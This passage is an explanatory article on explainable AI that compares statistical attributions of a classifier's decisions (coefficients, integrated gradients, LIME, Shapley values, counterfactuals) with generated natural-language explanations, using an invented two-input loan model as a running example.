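# Statistical accounts of a classifier's decision boundary and generated natural-language explanations: what each can and cannot deliver

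## Two kinds of answer to why a classifier decided as it did

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, healthy or diseased for a scan, or approval or refusal for a loan application. Engineers usually build classifiers with machine learning, fitting the program's numerical parameters to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. When there are millions of parameters, nobody can read a rule off them. Researchers in explainable AI study how to find out why such a program assigned an input to one class and not another.

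Researchers use "explanation" for two different things. A statistical account describes how the classifier's output depends on its inputs, and an analyst computes it from the parameters or from repeated queries. A natural-language explanation is generated text that gives reasons for the decision. A person who asks "why did the bank refuse me?" might receive either one and take it for the answer. The two can contradict each other, as a model small enough to check by hand shows.

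### A loan model with two inputs

The model, the applicant and the lender here are invented. The classifier has two inputs, income and debt. The lender standardizes both, subtracting the average over all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, so that an income of z1 = −1 lies one standard deviation below the average. From the standardized income z1 and debt z2 the model computes a score, the log-odds of approval (the natural logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal):

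log-odds = 0.5 + 1.2·z1 − 0.8·z2

The lender approves an application when the log-odds exceed 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to the other, here the straight line where the formula equals 0. This type of model is called logistic regression, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts it among the models that a person with some training can understand directly.

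An applicant has z1 = −1 and z2 = 0.5. The log-odds are 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −1.1, which gives a probability of about 0.25, so the lender refuses the loan.

A statistical account of the refusal can start from the average applicant, whose inputs are both 0 and whose log-odds are therefore 0.5. Relative to that baseline, this applicant's income contributes −1.2 and the debt −0.4, which brings the log-odds to −1.1. The account can also give a counterfactual, a changed input for which the decision would differ. Raising z1 by about 0.92 (1.1 divided by 1.2) without changing the debt would bring the applicant to the boundary.

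Suppose the lender also runs a text generator trained on past letters from loan officers. It writes, "We could not approve your loan because your income is low and you have only been in your job for a short time." Length of employment is not an input to the classifier, so changing it from three weeks to thirty years leaves the log-odds at −1.1. The letter also omits the debt, which did count against the applicant. Even so, it is clear and polite, and it sounds like something a bank would write.

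The numbers in the statistical account are exact, but they also depend on choices. If the lender demanded a probability of 0.7, the contributions would not change, but the required rise in z1 would grow to about 1.62. If the analyst compared the applicant with someone else whose z1 is −1, income would contribute nothing. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) raise this difficulty about salary in a loan decision in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. If a classifier accepts only valid salaries, the analyst must compare the applicant's salary with another valid salary, and it is unclear which.

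### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

A letter can read well and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names to the two qualities involved. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example of how the two can differ is a generator that learns from human-written explanations and adds a text after the model has decided. They write that plausibility dominates in such a system and faithfulness is not guaranteed. The lack of a guarantee does not make an explanation false. The invented letter is right about income, but the generator has no step that would have kept employment out.

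A third quality of an explanation is its simulatability, which is how much it helps a person predict the model's behavior on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model itself simulatable when a person can make such predictions, and describes two tests. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Suppose a new loan applicant has z1 = 0.5, z2 = 1.5 and ten years in the same job. A reader with the coefficients can calculate log-odds of −0.1 and predict a refusal, but a reader with only the letter would expect approval, because the income is above average and the job is secure.

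An explanation can have any one of the three qualities without the others. The pair "−1.2 and −0.4" is faithful, but an applicant who does not know the baseline, the scale or the standardized inputs will not find it persuasive and cannot use it to predict a neighbor's outcome. The letter's clause about employment, on its own, is only plausible. If residents of the harbor district tend to have low incomes and high debts, the rule "refuse anyone from the harbor district" might match the model on 95 of 100 applicants. That rule would provide simulatability, but it would be unfaithful because address is not an input, and few applicants would accept it as a reason.

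The harbor rule has a real and more troubling counterpart. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both, an explanation that cites race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately while misdescribing how the models compute them.

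Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 responses from 32 trained students and found no sign that the students' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them predict the model's output. A combined format that the students rated among the best changed their accuracy on a table of income data by 0.33 percentage points, while LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input, raised it by 11.25. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a different problem in tests where a language model stands in for the human reader. They hid the class names behind labels such as "Class 0" so that the stand-in could not solve the task itself. An "explanation" that only named the hidden class then outscored every genuine concept-based explanation in the comparison. A high simulatability score can therefore come from information unrelated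 to how the model works.

Usefulness in a task is also a poor proxy for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what mattered to the model. They conclude that human judgment should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. The loan letter is an exception only because the whole model fits on one line. Nobody can look up the right answer for a large network, so researchers use indirect tests. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects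 of faithfulness.

Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation of a complex model is an approximation, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They want to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of classing explanations as faithful or unfaithful. Rudin also treats explanations as approximations, but she argues that one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust any of them. She wants lenders and courts to use models that need no separate explanation. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can identify *where* an explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring faithfulness separately for different regions of the input space, which would largely answer Rudin's objection if someone could do it reliably.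 In 2020 they could only pose this as a challenge to the field.

### Behavior, computation and justification

Part of the difficulty is that people who ask why the lender refused may want to know different things. One may want to know which applicants the model puts on each side of the boundary. Another may want to know what computation produced this refusal. A third, quite possibly the applicant, wants to know whether the refusal was right.

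The loan model's coefficients describe both its behavior and its computation. In larger models, behavior doesn't reveal computation, because different computations can yield the same decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues accordingly distinguish work on how a model functions internally from work on how it behaves. Confusing the two has had consequences outside research. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The fitted model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond the correlations with age and criminal history. In her view, ProPublica had described a trend in the outputs, and she would rename many so-called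 explanations "summaries of predictions". The same confusion could arise over employment in the loan example. If people new to their jobs tend to have low incomes, the lender will refuse them more often, and a report of that fact would accurately describe the model's behavior across the population but misdescribe its computation.

Whether the refusal was right is a separate question from why the classifier made it. If nine in ten past borrowers with this applicant's income and debt repaid in full, the statistical account is still exact, but the refusal looks like a mistake. If an experienced loan officer regards three weeks in a job as a sound reason to refuse, the generated letter contains a respectable justification that played no part in the decision.

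Several papers draw this distinction in nearly the same way. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification explains why a decision is good, without necessarily aiming to explain the actual decision-making process. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, distinguish why a behavior occurred from why it is correct. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, use the terms "why" and "why-should". The two are more closely tied in legal reason-giving, as *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes it. There, an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification includes that explanation and adds why the decision is right and just. The letter could count as a justification under the looser 2017 definition, but not under the legal one,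 because the factor it cites had no influence on the refusal.

Justification can also concern the model as a whole. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word only for whether an institution may defensibly use a model on everyone it decides about. They divide justification into an epistemic part, which is reliability, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy. Experts can establish reliability from the model's track record on unseen data, without looking inside the model. An individual counterfactual serves a different purpose, which Huang and Grote call recourse. An applicant who learns that a loan would have been approved with $5,000 more income can plan for the next application. Similarly, the figure of 0.92 in the loan example locates the boundary for the applicant but gives no reason to think the boundary is in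 the right place.

Górski would put justification first. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, how a result came about, and the context of justification, the reasons that support it, and he argues that borrowers need legal justification as well as technical explanation. He has a point, because two contributions on a log-odds scale give a refused borrower little to argue with. But a justification that does not reflect the model can make a bad decision look respectable, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that seemingly rational grounds may discourage people from contesting decisions they ought to contest. Generated justification also has legitimate uses. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) built a text generator that draws on knowledge of the subject area to help people without machine-learning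 expertise decide whether to believe a prediction. In their experiment, the text significantly improved people's judgments of which predictions were accurate. For that purpose it makes sense to discuss the world as well as the model, provided that nobody mistakes the text for a report of the computation.

### Source and format

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, distinguish between extracting an insight from a model and communicating it to someone in terms they understand. Describing the contrast as numbers against words confuses these two steps. Computing SHAP values, a widely used set of contribution scores, is extraction. For Calderon and Reichart, the values become an explanation once somebody displays them and guides the reader in interpreting them. In the loan example, extraction ends with −1.2, −0.4 and 0.92. If one standard deviation of income is $20,000,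 communicating the 0.92 means telling the applicant that about $18,300 more a year, with the same debt, would have brought the application to the threshold.

Communicating an explanation always leaves something out. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) says that the complete model and its training data might amount to a complete explanation, but no human could comprehend it. Gilpin and colleagues note that the image classifier ResNet has about 50 million parameters and performs some 10 billion operations to classify one picture. Some simplification is necessary, but they consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust when users cannot understand its limits.

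The format of an explanation does not show where its content came from, so a reader has to check the source to judge what the explanation is worth. "Your income accounts for three quarters of the gap between your score and the average applicant's, and your debt for the rest" is a verbalized attribution, an ordinary English sentence whose content comes entirely from the coefficients. A designer could also turn the letter into a bar chart, with 60% for income and 40% for employment, but the chart would have no more connection with the model than the letter had.

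Researchers also combine the two sources. Sun's thesis presents two systems that do this. The first feeds the input words with the highest attribution scores into a text generator through an added network layer. The second steers the generator, as it writes, towards agreements and conflicts in the evidence that bear on the model's uncertainty. The first system's explanations scored as more faithful in tests that inserted words into the input and checked whether the text mentioned those that changed the prediction. The generator still produces the final wording, so users need to check that the text matches the attribution and that the attribution matches the model.

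## How a statistical account is computed from a classifier

The statistics an analyst can compute depend on how much access the classifier's owner grants. A lender's own engineers can read every parameter. A contractor might get the model's derivatives, and an outside auditor might get only a web form that accepts applications and returns decisions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, sort explanation methods for language classifiers similarly, by the information each method uses. This section starts with methods that need full access and ends with those that need only queries.

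### Coefficients and the decision boundary

An analyst who has the loan model's formula, log-odds = 0.5 + 1.2·z1 − 0.8·z2, can start with its coefficients. Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds of approval when that input rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. The odds ratio is e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 for income and e^−0.8 ≈ 0.45 for debt, so one more standard deviation of debt cuts the odds by more than half.

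These factors are the same for every applicant, but their effect on the probability depends on the applicant's starting probability. One more standard deviation of income would raise the probability for the refused applicant (z1 = −1, z2 = 0.5) from 0.25 to 0.52. For an applicant with log-odds of 3, it would raise the probability only from 0.95 to about 0.99.

The coefficients also give the applicant's distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the log-odds divided by the length of the coefficient vector:

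distance = 1.1 / √(1.2² + 0.8²) = 1.1 / √2.08 ≈ 0.76

The nearest point on the boundary is at about z1 = −0.37 and z2 = 0.08, so the shortest way across combines a higher income with a lower debt. The earlier figure of 0.92 is larger than this shortest distance because it holds debt fixed. In both figures, one standard deviation of income counts the same as one standard deviation of debt, which an applicant might well dispute.

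For a model this small, the boundary and a note of which side means approval are enough to reproduce every decision. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) extend this idea to all classifiers in *How to Explain Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation of a classifier as a second model that assigns the same class to every possible input and in which the effect of each parameter on the output is known everywhere. Their first theorem states that such an interpretation is equivalent to the decision boundary. The boundary divides the inputs into regions with one class each. These regions determine every decision, and the boundary can be recovered from the decisions by finding where they change.

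The theorem is limited by the definition it relies on, which covers only the assigned class. If the lender doubled all three numbers in the formula, the boundary would not move, but the refused applicant's probability of approval would drop from 0.25 to 0.10. The boundary also doesn't show how the model reaches its decisions. So the claim that interpreting a classifier amounts to giving its boundary is right for someone who asks which applicants the lender accepts, but too strong for someone who asks how confident the model was or what it computed.

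Finding the boundary of a large model is the harder part. Dong and colleagues begin with neural networks built from weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. An analyst could in principle write down all the formulas, but each hidden unit can be on or off, so 40 units allow about a trillion combinations. Dong and colleagues therefore work out the formulas only for regions that contain sampled inputs.

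For networks with curved activation functions, the method first replaces the curves with straight segments. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, one such network classified 88.44% of pictures correctly and its five-segment replacement 88.51%. The similar accuracy is encouraging, but two networks with equal accuracy can make mistakes on different pictures and so have different boundaries. In 2021 Dong and colleagues described calculating a black-box model's boundary as an open problem.

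### Gradients and integrated gradients

An analyst who cannot list every linear piece can still use the gradient to find the piece that contains a particular input. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call gradients a natural analog of a linear model's coefficients. In the loan model, the gradient of the log-odds is (1.2, −0.8) for every applicant. The gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times as large, or about (0.22, −0.15) for the refused applicant and almost zero for anyone far from the boundary.

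A gradient can therefore be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. The gradient correctly shows that small changes at x = 2 have no effect, but it does not account for the output being 1 and not 0.

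Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, addresses that question. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients along the way. The contribution of feature i is

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the ReLU example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, as it should. The contributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the loan model the gradient never changes, so the method returns the familiar −1.2 and −0.4. For deep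 networks Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with between 20 and 300 evaluations.

The method assumes that the chosen baseline reasonably represents the absence of a feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how the attributions depend on the baseline, using the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives half of the attribution. With the baseline (1, 0), the second feature receives all of it, because the first never changes. Both results are correct for their baselines. Similarly, in an image with a black baseline, a pixel that is already black receives a contribution of 0, even if the classifier recognized a mole by its darkness.

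Using a straight path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. On the straight path x1 is always the smaller number, so it receives all the credit. If the analyst instead switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over both orders, each feature receives half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

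### LIME

Gradients are of no use for a forest of decision trees, whose output moves in jumps, and an outside auditor cannot obtain them anyway. The auditor can still submit altered inputs and see what happens. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this into a general procedure, LIME. For a text classifier it works as follows:

1. Represent the document as a list of its words, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent.
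2. Create a large number of variants, 5,000 for example, by deleting words at random.
3. Ask the classifier for its output f on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original document and σ sets the width of the neighborhood.
5. Choose at most K words and fit a linear formula g to the outputs, making the weighted sum of the squared differences (f − g)² as small as possible.

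The coefficients of g are the explanation. They show which words push the output up or down near this document. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the procedure to a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. In one post, the words that contributed most to the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure had not revealed this problem. The classifier had learned to use "Posting" because the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

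LIME assumes that a straight line can approximate the model within the chosen neighborhood. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model curves sharply, but the analyst can measure how badly g fits the variants and report that error with the explanation. Choosing the width σ is harder, because a line fitted to a short stretch of a curve can have a quite different slope from one fitted to a long stretch. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that local models of this kind can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one variable. Random sampling also makes the results vary, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this variation as statistical uncertainty in the explanation.

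### Shapley values and the AND/OR example

Averaging over the order in which features arrive, as in the min(x1, x2) example, is an old idea from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For a classifier with d features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

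where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is what feature i adds to a given set. The first is the probability that exactly this set is already present when i arrives, if all orders of arrival are equally likely.

Two simple lending rules show what the formula can miss. Each uses two facts, whether the applicant has a guarantor and whether the applicant has collateral, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The AND rule approves people who have both, and the OR rule approves people who have at least one. The baseline is an applicant with neither, whom both rules refuse. The applicant compared with this baseline has both a guarantor and collateral.

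| Order of arrival | AND: guarantor, collateral | OR: guarantor, collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Collateral first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The AND and OR rules give this applicant the same Shapley values, but if the guarantor withdraws, the AND rule refuses the loan and the OR rule still approves it. Shapley values fairly divide the difference in output between this applicant and the baseline among the features. They do not show what happens when one feature is removed. A reader who takes "0.5 for the guarantor" to mean that the guarantor is needed will be wrong under the OR rule.

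Whether LIME's coefficients differ between the two rules depends on the neighborhood. If the analyst gives all four combinations of guarantor and collateral equal weight and fits a linear formula with a constant term, LIME also returns 0.5 and 0.5 for both rules. If the neighborhood is so narrow that the applicant with neither gets almost no weight, the coefficients approach 1 and 1 under AND, and 0 and 0 under OR. Somebody worried about losing the guarantor would want these second coefficients, but the analyst gets them only by choosing σ with that question in mind.

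The problem also arises with features that are not yes-or-no. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the Shapley value conceptually limited for models that are not sums of separate effects. Its example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is unknown, the expected product is 0, so the Shapley formula divides the output equally among the features, whatever their values. With x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 10, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though adding 0.1 to x1 doubles the product and adding 0.1 to x2 raises it by only 1%. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit of this kind for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

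SHAP is the best-known way of applying Shapley's formula to machine learning. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define v(S) as the model's average output, given that the features in S have the same values as in the input being explained. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The contributions add up to the output, an absent feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature's effect stays the same or grows in every combination. For the loan model with independent inputs, each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its difference from the average, which again gives −1.2 for income and −0.4 for debt.

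For larger models the cost is a problem, because d features form 2^d sets, more than a million for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the sets and fits a linear formula to the outputs, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. A set with |S| of the d features receives the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee show that with these weights, a fit over all the sets returns the Shapley values exactly. LIME's exponential weights have no such justification, although an analyst who wants a local answer may still prefer them. For decision trees there is also an exact shortcut, TreeSHAP, whose running time does not double with each added feature.

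### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

The person with a guarantor and collateral could learn more from a counterfactual than from two Shapley values. Losing either the guarantor or the collateral changes the decision under the AND rule, while under the OR rule the person would have to lose both. Wachter and colleagues propose explaining decisions with counterfactuals, which a person can use without knowing anything about the model.

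To find one, Wachter and colleagues hold the model's parameters fixed and adjust the input. If x is the actual input, f the model and y′ the desired output, they look for an x′ that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes a wrong output and the second penalizes distance from the actual input. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Despite their paper's title, their search uses an optimizer that needs gradients, so whoever runs it needs more access to the classifier than the person who receives the result. An auditor with only a web form would have to look for a suitable x′ by trial and error.

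Which counterfactual is nearest depends on d, the distance measure. For the refused loan applicant, straight-line distance gives the point found earlier, with income 0.63 higher and debt 0.42 lower. Summing the absolute changes instead gives an income rise of 0.92 and no change in debt, because a unit of income moves the log-odds further than a unit of debt. Wachter and colleagues favor summing absolute changes after dividing each by how much the feature typically varies, since this tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features. Usually several counterfactuals are valid. The applicant could also reach the boundary by reducing debt by about 1.38 with the same income. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set, because the nearest counterfactual may involve something the person cannot change.

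A careless choice of distance measure can make the search propose impossible values. The researchers show this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. For one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search using squared straight-line distance proposed a race of −1.0, although the only real values are 0 for white and 1 for black. When they restricted race to those two values, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4. It proposed a believable grade average of 2.9, with an exam score of 34.1, only when they also adjusted for the features' different spreads.

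In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for the black students changed race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to cross the decision boundary.

For images, this search is mathematically the same as the one researchers use to fool a classifier. They look for the smallest change that alters the image's class, and they often find changes that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. An altered image like this shows where the boundary is, but it would not help anyone understand how the classifier identifies cats.

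### Correlated inputs

Inputs that never occur in reality also cause difficulty for attributions. Suppose the lender records income twice, once from tax returns (t) and once from bank statements (b), and that the two standardized figures have been identical for every past applicant. Training could then produce either of two models:

Model A: log-odds = 0.5 + 1.2·t

Model B: log-odds = 0.5 + 1.2·b

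Model A has weights (1.2, 0) on the two figures t and b, and model B has weights (0, 1.2). Both models make the same prediction for everyone in the data, so no test on that data can distinguish them. But A's boundary is the line t = −0.42, and B's is the perpendicular line b = −0.42. If an applicant has t = 1 and b = −1, perhaps because of an error in the records, model A gives log-odds of 1.7 and approves, while model B gives −0.7 and refuses.

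To compute Shapley values for an ordinary applicant with t = b = −1, relative to the average applicant, the analyst has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to draw its value from the whole population, regardless of the features that are present. This is known as the interventional or marginal version. It assigns (−1.2, 0) to model A and (0, −1.2) to model B, which matches the feature each model uses, but it requires querying the models about people whose two incomes differ, and the data contain no such people.

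The conditional, or observational, version instead draws the absent feature from people who share the known values. Knowing t then reveals b, and vice versa, so whichever feature is added first receives the full −1.2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives (−0.6, −0.6) for both models. This version stays within the data, but it cannot distinguish two models with different boundaries, and it assigns half the credit to a feature that the model does not use.

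In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the effect on health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received credit under the conditional version because it correlates with the inputs. Similarly, length of employment, the false reason in the invented letter, could receive a conditional Shapley value for the loan refusal if people new to their jobs tend to have low incomes.

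Credit can move between features even when they are not exact duplicates. *RelShap* (2026) gives the example of a linear model in which the first feature determines the second, but the second does not determine the first. The conditional version moves to the first feature half of the credit that the second would have under the interventional version. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

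Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general, and that the analyst must choose between describing the model and describing the data. In the first of two supporting experiments, they trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value is the change in output from resetting that feature. The experiment also assumes that a person can change one feature while all the others stay fixed. Still, it fairly represents the applicant's interest in what this lender's model does.

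In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and tested which version ranked those 40 higher. The conditional version recovered more of them. The model was a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and a biologist looking for genes to test would not want the explanation to repeat that arbitrary pick. Chen and colleagues also point out that one could instead train a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

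In practice, analysts often use whichever version their software defaults to. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then simplified the computation by assuming independent features, which amounts to the interventional version. Recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP default to that version, as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes. The conditional version is harder to compute because the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on each other. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the conditional version is highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive results.

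The interventional version is the better default for a refused applicant who asks what the lender's model did, because it assigns zero attribution to features the model doesn't use. An auditor looking for discrimination has reason to compute both versions. As Chen and colleagues observe, a model can depend implicitly on a sensitive feature that its designers excluded, and the conditional version can reveal this. Such a finding would still describe the model's behavior, not its computation.

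### Checking the numbers and naming the features

All these methods produce numbers that someone else can recompute. If the lender reports contributions of −1.2 and −0.4 relative to the average applicant, their sum must equal −1.1 minus 0.5, which it does. If the lender tells the applicant that a rise in income of 0.7 would have been enough, a single query can refute the claim by showing that the log-odds would be −0.26 and the model would still reject the application. Researchers can also test a method as a whole, for example by randomizing a network's parameters and checking whether the attributions change. The letter about employment contained no numbers to recompute, although a query would refute it too.

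Recomputing a number requires the settings that produced it. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them alongside a study's results. When inputs are correlated, for example, the reader has to know how the analyst treated absent features. Even with this information, recomputing the number only shows that the arithmetic is right. The arithmetic behind the 0.5 for the guarantor is right, but the number still misleads a reader who wants to know whether the guarantor is needed.

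The methods also need features that mean something to a person. Income and debt do, so the values −1.2 and −0.4 are easy to put into words. An image classifier works on pixels, and knowing the contribution of the pixel in row 112, column 87 doesn't help a person understand the classification. Language models have a milder form of this problem because they process text in fragments that may be shorter than words.

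Ribeiro and colleagues deal with this by computing the explanation on different features from those the model uses. For text they switch whole words on and off, even when the classifier works with numerical codes for words, and for images they gray out patches of similar neighboring pixels. These substitute features cannot express some reasons for a decision. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" based on the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot describe.

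Another approach is to look for human concepts inside the network, for example with a probe, or to build them in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that attribution often measures local sensitivity, which may differ from the effect of a change that matters to people. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to pass its computation through a layer of named concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. This layer's contributions to each output add up exactly. The training also hides random parts of the text, so the model learns a representation of a missing word, which the analyst can use instead of inventing a baseline the model has never encountered.

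Steerling-8B's developers report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Part of each prediction still passes through a channel without named concepts, so an exact sum for that part only gives the contributions of unnamed features.

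## How natural-language explanations are produced

A program that writes explanations is usually a trained model too. Its designers choose what information it receives and what its output must match during training, and these choices largely determine whether the text has any connection with the classifier. In the invented loan example, neither choice ruled out the false reason about employment.

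### Extracted rationales

An explanation is safest when it uses words the classifier itself received. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together to predict ratings from beer reviews. The generator selects words from the whole review, and the encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. If the encoder predicts five stars for appearance from "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", that phrase is the rationale.

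The training minimizes a cost with three parts:

cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ1 · (number of selected words) + λ2 · (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The squared error forces the selection to be sufficient for the prediction, λ1 keeps it short, and λ2 favors phrases over scattered words. The training objective includes no human rationales. Even a 20-word review allows more than a million selections, so Lei and colleagues sample a few at each step and average the gradients. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that training is still difficult because the two networks have to learn together from ratings alone.

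For appearance, the generator selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. An attention-based comparison model reached 80.6%. These figures show that the selections were on topic, but the better reason to trust them is that the encoder received only the selected words. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method performed about as well as a model given the full text, while in most cases using at most 30% of it.

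The generator reads the full text, and the method does not explain how it chooses words. In principle, the two networks could learn a code in which the generator selects "the" for good beers and "a" for bad ones. Such a rationale would be short and sufficient for the prediction, but useless to a reader. The method also creates a new predictor, so a lender could not use it to explain a classifier already in use.

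Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, place a similar restriction on an image classifier. One network receives the picture and outputs answers to yes-or-no questions about it. A second network selects the questions, such as whether the animal has whiskers, and predicts the class without receiving the picture. The answers are therefore a complete record of the evidence it used. The questions match named attributes only because an extra term in the training loss pulls the answers towards attributes that people have annotated. Without that term, the networks learn their own distinctions, which have no names. Even with it, the first network may output "yes" for whiskers because it detects something that usually accompanies them.

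### Generators trained on human-written text

Free-text explanations usually come from a separate generator that imitates human writing. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks et al., 2016) describes one built for a classifier of 200 North American bird species. The generator received the classifier's image features and predicted species, and learned from five sentences written about each of 11,788 photographs. The people who wrote these sentences were describing the birds and had not been asked to explain any classification.

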